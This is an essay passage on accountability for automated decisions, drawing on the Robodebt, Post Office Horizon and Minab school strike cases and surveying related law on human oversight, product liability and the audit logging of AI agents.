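The mock jurors learned what had happened from a short description, but after a real failure it can take years to find out who knew about a fault and who could have fixed it. Inquiries and reporters have uncovered enough about three cases to compare them. An Australian welfare department demanded money that people didn't owe, because a program had estimated their income badly. The British Post Office relied on faulty accounting software to prosecute the people who ran its branches. The US military bombed a school in Iran during a campaign in which it used an AI system to prepare targets. In each case we can ask who knew that the system could be wrong, who could have stopped it, who could object, and who answered for it afterwards.

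### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Robodebt was a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. People's benefits depended on their earnings each fortnight, which they reported themselves. The department also had their yearly earnings from the tax office. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department treated the difference as unreported income.

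Suppose a shop assistant earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and truthfully reports earning nothing. For simplicity, say the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What averaging says she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
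| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due if the average were true | $50 | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The apparent overpayment comes to $5,850 over the 13 fortnights, though she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income for the months she worked, but that doesn't reduce the apparent debt, because she claimed no benefits then. The method is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people with steady jobs seldom need benefits.

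Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove it. Here the department asked people to prove that they had not under-reported their income, and demanded the money if they couldn't. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a café that had closed five years earlier. Anyone who had moved house and never saw the letter could end up with a debt by default. Jones reports in *Fearful and forceless* that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people.

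### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a system from the technology company Fujitsu. Suppose a subpostmaster takes £2,000 in cash to a second branch that she runs in a village hall, and records its arrival. The screen freezes, she presses Enter three more times, and Horizon records four deliveries. The accounts now show that the village branch received £8,000, so £6,000 seems to be missing. A fault much like this one came to light at Dalmellington, in Scotland, in 2015.

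The Post Office expected her to make up the £6,000 loss. She could pay it herself, or sign accounts she knew to be wrong so that she could open the next morning. If she signed, the Post Office could charge her with false accounting, and if she couldn't explain the gap, it could charge her with theft. It brought most of these cases itself, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also investigated and prosecuted the supposed crime. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people faced prosecution, that only 50 to 60 escaped conviction, and that some 236 went to prison.

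A change in the law had made such cases easier for prosecutors to win. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this was impractical and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by people entering the wrong data. Parliament repealed the requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works properly unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The accused therefore had to find evidence of a fault, while Fujitsu held the error logs. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, tried repeatedly to get more of the system's records for her trial in 2010, mostly without success. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

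The presumption saves time when nobody has reason to doubt a phone bill, but it is unfair when only the party relying on the records has the evidence that could rebut it. The barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed in 2021 that anyone who relies on a computer's records should first disclose the system's known errors and audits and, if these raise a doubt, prove that the system was reliable. This seems better than restoring the old rule, which would make prosecutors vouch for every phone record, but it still depends on an honest search for known errors. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on changing the presumption from January to April 2025, which did not itself change the law.

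### Minab and the Maven system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported 182.

People who knew the preliminary findings of a US military investigation told The New York Times (2026) that the US was responsible. They said officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had drawn up the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The data labelled the school building as military because it had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the school and the base. Satellite images also showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink.

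The military prepared its strikes with the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven puts satellite images, drone feeds and other intelligence on one screen, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. Maven also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, though accounts of its role differ. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school, and Central Command's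 head, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack.

Officials told The New York Times that the error was probably a common human one, not a result of new technology. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises a later Bloomberg investigation that gives AI a larger role. Officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had too much confidence in Maven and expected it to detect old or contradictory intelligence. Both accounts could be true. The error was in the database before Maven used it, and the officers may have checked less because they thought Maven was checking.

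Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both Palantir and Bloomberg's sources are right, each side thought the other was responsible for finding stale records. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to prevent such a misunderstanding by requiring someone to understand both a system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

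### Who knew

In each case, people inside the institution or its supplier had noticed the problem well before the worst of the harm. The Law Society Journal reports that in November 2014, before Robodebt began, the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing on the plan. A royal commission later found that the briefing indicated that averaging would need a change in the law and would probably get people's fortnightly income wrong. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

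Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the Post Office inquiry, concluded that Fujitsu employees knew Horizon had "bugs, errors and defects". He found that Post Office officials should have known too, but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in The Independent, *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*). In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister, advised the Post Office that its expert witness from Fujitsu had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. Convicted subpostmasters did not see that advice until 2020.

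An American intelligence analyst recorded changes at the Minab site in 2019, but in a system not linked to the main targeting database. Seven years later, that database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. The targeting databases also carried warnings that some of their records on Iran were out of date. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reported for CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes. Two of his sources said the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", and that doing so contributed directly to the strike on the school.

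A database link might have carried the analyst's note to the people choosing targets. It would have done little for Robodebt, where officials left out a legal problem they had already heard about. Adding information to a system helps when it hasn't reached the people who need it, but when someone is withholding it, the institution needs a person who can demand it and whose promotion doesn't depend on whoever is withholding it.

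### Who could have stopped it

Robodebt needed a minister's permission and a cabinet committee's approval, so several people could have stopped it before it started. The expected savings gave them a reason not to ask many questions. The royal commission found that the February briefing linked averaging to 866,857 planned checks and savings of about $1 billion. If staff had needed real payslips for each case, they could have made far fewer checks, and much of the saving would have been lost. The preface to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) calls it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality".

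Lawyers might have forced officials to address the question, but the royal commission found that the chief counsel at Human Services had dishonestly held back advice in 2017 because she expected her superiors not to want it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that she had not acted corruptly. *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes a related episode at Social Services, where the legal team sought advice to justify averaging while others were questioning whether it was lawful. A lawyer in this position is like a reviewer whose employer wants every case approved.

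An institution that ignores the first warning about a system has more to lose by acting on the next one. The Post Office could have dropped a prosecution at any time, but admitting a fault in one case would have cast doubt on every earlier conviction that relied on Horizon. That would have meant reopening a few cases in the first year, but hundreds after ten years.

The commanders who approved the strikes at Minab had the power to wait. The New York Times reports that officers at Central Command are responsible for checking what the intelligence agencies send them, but that they sometimes don't in a fast-moving situation. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a proper check of one target took an analyst four hours, 100 analysts could check 1,000 targets in about a week, and the two agencies that help develop targets have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at military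 commands. The US and Israel had chosen when to start the war, so lack of time would be a better excuse for an officer who received the list that morning than for the people who set the schedule.

Some of the people whose job was to slow decisions down had gone. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites a ProPublica report that the Pentagon had eliminated around 90% of its programme for preventing civilian harm, which once had about 200 staff. Central Command's team of ten had shrunk to one before officials refilled a few of the posts. We can't know whether a larger team would have caught the error, but such teams look for mismatches like this one, between an old file and a recent photograph.

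### Who was able to object

Contestability means an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision before someone who can change it. Robodebt had some contestability, because people could appeal to a tribunal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the tribunal's first tier rejected averaging in numerous cases. The department accepted the results for the people who had appealed but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, so a person who got a letter could not easily learn that others had already won.

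Complaints also reached the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating within the law. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the investigation. The royal commission found that the department had falsely told the Ombudsman that its 2014 legal advice concerned a different proposal. The scheme ran for more than two years after the Ombudsman's conclusion. Public accountability failed because the Ombudsman, despite asking the right question, relied on the department for the answer.

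Subpostmasters could object only one at a time, and the Post Office had the records and far more money. Many thought they were the only ones with unexplained losses. When more than 500 of them sued together, they began to win, and in 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls. By then the Post Office had agreed to pay them £58 million, but most of it went on legal fees.

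The children and teachers in Minab had no way to object. Reuters found that the school had its own website and appeared in a local business listing, as The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports. Anyone who searched for the school could have found it, but the school had no way to make an American officer search. When the people at risk can't appeal, only an insider can object for them, and insiders may have had reason to keep quiet. Cohen's sources said the White House and the defence secretary became upset with the leaders of the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2025, after its assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted the president. The agency's director later lost his job.

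People can't object to a program they don't know about. The Australian information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four disclosed that they automate decisions, more than two years after the royal commission recommended plain explanations on departments' websites.

### Who answered

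Australians got the fullest explanation. The government cancelled the debts based on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. The royal commission questioned ministers and officials in public and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. Its inspector then found that the anti-corruption commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and another official reopened the matter.

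In its March 2026 report, the commission found that two of the six, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they prepared the cabinet proposal. The commission cleared the other four of corruption, including Morrison, who had since been prime minister. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use key admissions people had made to the investigation.

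This is a trade-off between answerability and punishment, much like the one in aviation's scheme for reporting mistakes. The families of people who received false debts might reasonably accept it if they could hear the answers. But the commission questioned 39 witnesses in private, a decision that *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, in Independent Australia, criticises. The published report names the witnesses and sets out the evidence, but the public couldn't watch them testify.

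The Post Office has paid a great deal in compensation, but nobody has yet faced trial for the wrongful prosecutions. In 2024 Parliament quashed the convictions by law, an unusual step. By October 2025 victims had received more than £1.2 billion, according to Railton's *We apologise unreservedly*. The first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, covered compensation and the harm to victims, which included 13 suicides. Williams left the question of fault to a later volume. According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, that volume would appear in September 2026 at the earliest, and even that date was unlikely.

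Police are waiting for that volume before they recommend charges. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028. They said this could take up to five years longer without more staff. Some of the victims are already dead or ill, and by then some of the people who ran the prosecutions may be dead or too ill to stand trial.

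The Pentagon has published no account of Minab. President Trump first blamed Iran. A general from outside Central Command investigated and, according to members of Congress, submitted a first version of the report in April. An official told Cohen that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of missteps. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that advisers to the defence secretary had told staff the report would not be released until after the elections on 3 November at the earliest. Newsweek reported that it was still unpublished on 26 November.

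Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US was directly responsible for the strike and had committed war crimes, which the US denies. Former officials have said that humans, not AI, are to blame. That is probably right, but no human has had to account for the strike. The public doesn't know who approved the target, whether anybody looked at a recent picture of it, or whether Maven or Claude processed it.

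### Arithmetic was enough

Robodebt divided a number by 26, a calculation anyone on benefits could have checked. Horizon was much larger, but it was ordinary accounting software that did not learn, and Fujitsu's engineers could trace its faults when they looked for them. In both cases, responsibility was still spread across many people. The argument that learning machines leave nobody to blame can't explain this, because people knew about the faults and had the power to act. The fourth camp explains it better, since Nissenbaum's barriers, such as many hands and the habit of blaming the computer, appeared in organisations that benefited from them.

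Minab is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for an arms agency. According to the New York Times, military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. They made this mistake without Maven or a language model, so an error of this kind doesn't require AI, though AI may have helped the military act on far more unverified records in a single day.

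Automation mattered in the other two cases too, mainly by making a bad practice easy to carry out on a large scale. A caseworker who had to phone each person before sending a demand would have heard about the lost job, but she could not have made 866,857 calls. Once a computer had produced a letter or a shortfall, the person who received it had to explain why the figure was wrong.

All three institutions treated records as true until someone disproved them, but the people who could have done so lacked the payslips or error logs, or didn't know the records existed. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which makes the attacker responsible for checking. Institutions could build that responsibility into their systems by letting records expire. A building that no analyst had looked at for a year would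 drop off the target list, and nobody would be asked to repay a debt based only on an average. Palantir has since developed tools that recheck intelligence and flag reasons to reject a target, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. These may help, but the databases already contained warnings, and commanders approved the strikes anyway. If the records had expired, someone would have had to renew them and sign for them.

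Some real targets and real debts would lapse because nobody had checked them. A welfare department can usually accept this, since it can still recover the debt next year, but an army under attack may not be able to wait. It would need a way to make exceptions and a record of who made them.

### When somebody listened

These three cases are well documented because they were disasters. We can't use them to estimate how often public bodies misuse software, or to judge whether clerks and paper files would have done better. Hindsight can also mislead us, because a large organisation gets many warnings and most may come to nothing. If a database flags thousands of records as old and nearly all are still accurate, ignoring one flag looks much less reckless before a school is hit than afterwards. We need to study cases where institutions acted on warnings to learn what made them do so.

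In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of Robodebt's income averaging did not comply with the law. Lawyers at Social Services had said much the same in 2014, but this time the government stopped the scheme within months. The warning was no clearer than before, but ignoring it was much riskier, because it came from someone the government could hardly overrule and a recipient, Deanna Amato, was challenging her debt in the Federal Court. By then hundreds of thousands of people had received false debts.

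Amsterdam stopped earlier, at the pilot stage. The city built a program called Smart Check to flag welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud, as Guo, Geiger and Braun reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates opposed it. Officials tested it for bias, adjusted it and piloted it on real applications in 2023. In the pilot, it was biased against different groups than before and did no better than the city's caseworkers, so the city abandoned it.

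The city went ahead with the pilot over the recipients' objections, so it did not simply take their advice. Officials' decision to measure the program against their own caseworkers before relying on it, and their willingness to publish a disappointing result, probably made the difference. They also had less to lose than their Australian counterparts, who had promised the cabinet a billion dollars before anyone had tested the method on even one fortnight's pay.

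## Can the law keep someone answerable?

The Australian government stopped Robodebt when continuing would have meant defending it in court against the advice of the government's own senior lawyer. A court can make an institution answer for a decision only if a rule applied to that decision and someone can prove the institution broke it. Lawmakers have been writing such rules for machine-assisted decisions. Some require a person to take part, some determine who pays when a machine does harm, and others make companies keep records and hand them over. Several of the most important rules did not yet apply at the start of December 2026.

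### A score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions, according to the National Law Review, include consent and decisions necessary for a contract. Even in these cases, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

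European data protection authorities have said that a token reviewer, such as someone paid to click "approve", doesn't stop a decision from counting as "solely" automated. They say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, closed a less obvious way round the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses personal data to calculate how likely someone is to repay a loan, and sells the score to banks. An applicant whom a bank had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but would not reveal how much weight it gave to each piece of data. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

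As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, nobody disputed that a computer had produced the score or that refusing credit was serious enough for Article 22. The dispute was over whether a score is a "decision". The court held that it is if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have nobody to question, because SCHUFA could say it had only done preparatory work and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The lawyer Ruth Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the duty to comply now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

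This approach is sensible because it depends on how people use a number rather than on who signs the letter. If an insurer in the EU used a program like nH Predict, and its reviewers nearly always ended coverage on the predicted day, the prediction might count as the decision.

The court didn't say how strong the reliance has to be. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score is probably covered, and one that refuses 60 after looking at each applicant's income probably isn't, but a bank that refuses 85 can't be sure. The refusal rate is also an imperfect guide, since a careful banker would often agree with an accurate score. A better test would be what the bank did when the rest of the file supported a different decision from the score.

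The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of EU data law. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a compromise draft among member states dropped the idea. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, governments have since agreed on their negotiating position, and talks will start once the European Parliament has its own. The original text applies in the meantime.

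### What the AI Act will require of reviewers

Article 22 says little about what the human reviewer must be able to do. The EU's AI Act goes into more detail for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, lending, welfare and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
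- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The list covers two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome and the knowledge to see when to use it. It leaves out time and motive. Article 26 partly makes up for this by requiring deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But even if a developer builds a good override button, a deployer could give each reviewer 300 cases a day, leaving little time to decide when to use it.

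Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and awareness is probably the wrong thing to require. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine in a simulator knew that a computer message alone wasn't enough evidence of a fire. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that by focusing on developers, the Act does too little about design and working conditions as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a training course mentions automation bias, but not whether a reviewer remembers the course while working. A limit on caseloads or a test with planted errors would be easier to enforce.

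The Act sets stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have verified it separately. A second person made no significant difference in Skitka's simulator, but those pairs watched the same instruments. Two people who each form their own view may do better. However, police and border officers are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a second check would matter most in cases like the wrongful arrest in Detroit.

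Article 14 was supposed to apply from August 2026. As Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports, amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The reason given in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are:

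| Type of system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as a credit-scoring program | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market, for use by public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Already on the market, for anyone else | Only after a significant change to its design |

The last row creates an odd incentive to leave serious faults unfixed. A company that sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling the program for years without meeting Article 14, as long as it leaves the design alone. Fixing a serious fault might count as a significant change, and then all the obligations would apply.

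The Act probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt at all, because it isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt applied a rule of that kind when it divided a yearly income by 26. Article 22 would be more useful against such a scheme, since it covers automated processing of any sort.

According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 makes it a crime for a professional deployer of a high-risk system to intentionally omit legally required human oversight, if this endangers life or safety. The deployer's company can also face fines and lose public contracts. The criminal penalty gives managers a personal reason to care about oversight, but the offence will probably apply to few cases until the AI Act's requirements take effect.

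### A clinician must decide

Several American states specify who must make health insurance decisions. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified clinician can refuse care as medically unnecessary. The clinician must consider the patient's history and the recommendation of the doctor who requested the treatment. Regulators can inspect an insurer's software, which may not base its findings solely on data about a group of patients. Texas has barred automated systems from making such refusals, even in part, since September 2025. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

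Even if Frances Walter's state had passed such a law, it would not have covered her, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage. But in February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment for nursing-home care. An insurer has to reassess the patient's condition before sending notice that payment will end. An honest reassessment of Walter on the 16th day would have been hard to reconcile with the prediction.

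A rule that only requires a physician's signature would have changed nothing, because a medical director had already approved the decision to stop paying for her care. Green's warning that a reviewer can make a bad tool look acceptable applies to these laws too. California's law is better than a signature rule because it specifies what the clinician has to consider. A regulator could pull 100 refusal letters at random and count how many mention a fact about the patient that the program didn't supply. If most only restate the prediction, the insurer is breaking the law, whoever signed them.

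### Weapons

No treaty yet sets how much control a person must keep over an autonomous weapon. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text. The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

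The laws of war still apply to whoever orders an attack. Commanders can also be guilty of their troops' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. That second rule is harder to apply to a machine, because a machine can't commit a crime. A treaty could settle this by giving commanders duties over the weapon, such as testing it and limiting where it goes. But someone would have to enforce those duties. The laws of war already require attackers to take precautions, and nobody has yet been held responsible for Minab.

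### A chatbot and a funeral

Courts can sometimes decide who pays under existing law. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death, and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, and another page on the same website said the airline gave no refunds after the journey. Air Canada refused to pay.

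In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and could not explain why a customer should check one part of its website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

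The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. A company that uses a machine instead of staff to answer customers shouldn't be able to deny responsibility for what the machine tells them. The tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot worked to reach this result, so Moffatt got the money without learning why the chatbot was wrong or whether anyone at Air Canada had tested it.

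### Paying without fault

Moffatt still had to show that the airline had been careless. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that under strict liability, victims only have to show that a defect in a product caused them damage. The EU has had strict liability for defective products since the 1980s. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends it to software, including AI, for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Products that reached the market earlier stay under the previous rules.

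Suppose an insulin pump adjusts its doses as it learns how a patient's body responds, and after six months it gives an overdose. Matthias would say that nobody is responsible, but the directive makes the question of who is responsible much less important. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software they still control, for example because they can send updates to the pump.

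The directive also deals with the problem of many hands. If the pump's manufacturer and the supplier of its software are both liable for a loss of €100,000, the patient can claim the whole amount from either, and the companies can argue afterwards about how to share it. A nurse's failure to notice the overdose doesn't reduce what either company owes the patient, which makes it harder to use the nurse as a moral crumple zone. A manufacturer also can't avoid liability to the victim by putting a disclaimer in its licence, a practice Nissenbaum complained about in 1996.

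Proving a defect in software is difficult for a patient, so the directive makes it easier. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the manufacturer refuses, or if the pump obviously malfunctioned in normal use, the court presumes that the pump was defective. If the case is still too technical for the patient to prove, the patient need only show that a defect was likely for the court to presume one. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. Seema Misra would have been much better off with rules like these when she asked for Horizon's records, because the court that tried her presumed that the computer had worked.

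But the directive wouldn't have helped her, because it covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of personal data files. If a program wrongly refuses someone a loan, a job or a benefit, they can't use the directive to recover the money. It applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, but not to a bank or hospital that just uses a product, unless it built the software itself or substantially modified it. The directive also exempts free software developed outside any business, so a volunteer project may owe nothing for what its agents do.

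One more exception resembles the pessimists' strongest case. A manufacturer owes nothing if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Countries may remove this defence. Inside Privacy found in June 2026 that nine of the ten countries with a bill or a new law had kept it, while Finland's draft left it out. Under that draft, a Finnish patient could receive compensation for a harm that nobody could have foreseen. The compensation would not imply that anyone was culpable, because the only question is whether the patient or the company should bear the loss.

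The Commission had planned a second law, the AI liability directive, to cover much of what the first leaves out. It would have helped people who blamed their loss on someone's carelessness, including a deployer's, by letting courts order disclosure and presume that the carelessness had caused the AI to do what it did. According to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, amid a wider retreat from regulation. Such claims now depend on national law. Italy's decree restores some of the proposed help by letting courts order the disclosure of logs and details of human oversight, and by presuming that a breach of the AI Act caused the damage. A certificate of compliance with the Act doesn't protect a company from a claim. In most other countries, someone who loses a job offer because a program was used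 carelessly has to prove far more without such help.

### Who has the records?

Most of these rules depend on someone being able to find out what happened. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and both developers and deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is too short for many disputes. The ruling in Frances Walter's case came more than a year after her insurer stopped paying. A company that kept its logs for only the minimum period could have deleted them by then.

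Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a serious decision about them using a high-risk system's output, even if a human makes the final choice. The 2026 amendments did not change that article, so the right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so a court may well find that nobody can use the right yet.

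Data protection law already gives people some access to reasons. A phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the credit agency had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, how it had used the customer's data. Giving the customer a formula would not be enough, but saying how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims a trade secret, an authority or court has to see the material and decide how much the customer gets. This kind of explanation is useful for an appeal, because someone who learns that a wrong address lowered their score by 40 points knows what to correct.

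But a company can only explain what it has recorded. Jankov and Piernot point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often doesn't have the evidence. Suppose a bank buys a lending tool from a software firm, which built it on a language model that a third company runs. The tool turns down an applicant in April, and she complains in October. The bank logged the tool's inputs and outputs, but not which version of the model was running, what instructions the software firm had given it, which documents it retrieved or where the firm had set the cut-off. The third company replaced the model in June. If the bank now says it can't explain the refusal, it may be telling the truth.

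The deployer's ignorance is a poor excuse, since it could have refused to buy a tool that came without those records. Deployers could require the records in their contracts, which already set prices and delivery dates. But a small bank may have little bargaining power over a large AI company, so the law may have to require the company to provide them.

Germany's new product liability law lets courts order suppliers and other third parties, as well as the defendant, to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). But a third party can refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and if it doesn't disclose evidence, the court doesn't presume that the product was defective. A third party that holds the most useful evidence may therefore have less reason than the defendant to produce it.

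### Auditing a group of agents

The problem gets worse when AI agents give one another instructions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a chain of records from the original data to the final action, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. These records would at least show where to look, but a company accused of causing an accident could still alter its own logs.

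*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system meant to prevent this. Every agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states what each command is supposed to change. The system seals the messages into a shared record, so anyone can check who sent what, in what order, and whether something is missing. After an accident, the system rules out commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then works out which of the others made a difference, and re-runs the events without each suspected cause to confirm that removing it would have prevented the harm or made it less likely.

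Each agent gets a grade between 0 and 1 for how much the outcome depended on what that agent did. Suppose a robot arm hits a worker because a planning agent sent it forward and a supervising agent failed to halt it. Either agent could have prevented the injury by acting differently, so each gets a grade of 1. If two planners had each sent a command that was enough on its own to cause the injury, preventing it would have required changing both commands, so each planner would get ½. The grades don't have to add up to 1, so Du and Chen avoid the assumption that Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem depends on. Du and Chen treat fault separately. To count as culpable, an agent must also have broken a duty that was on record beforehand.

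Better methods are needed for tracing failures in groups of agents. On an earlier benchmark, the best methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. On a benchmark Du and Chen built themselves, their system found the planted causes exactly and named no culprit for true accidents, whereas AI judges always named one.

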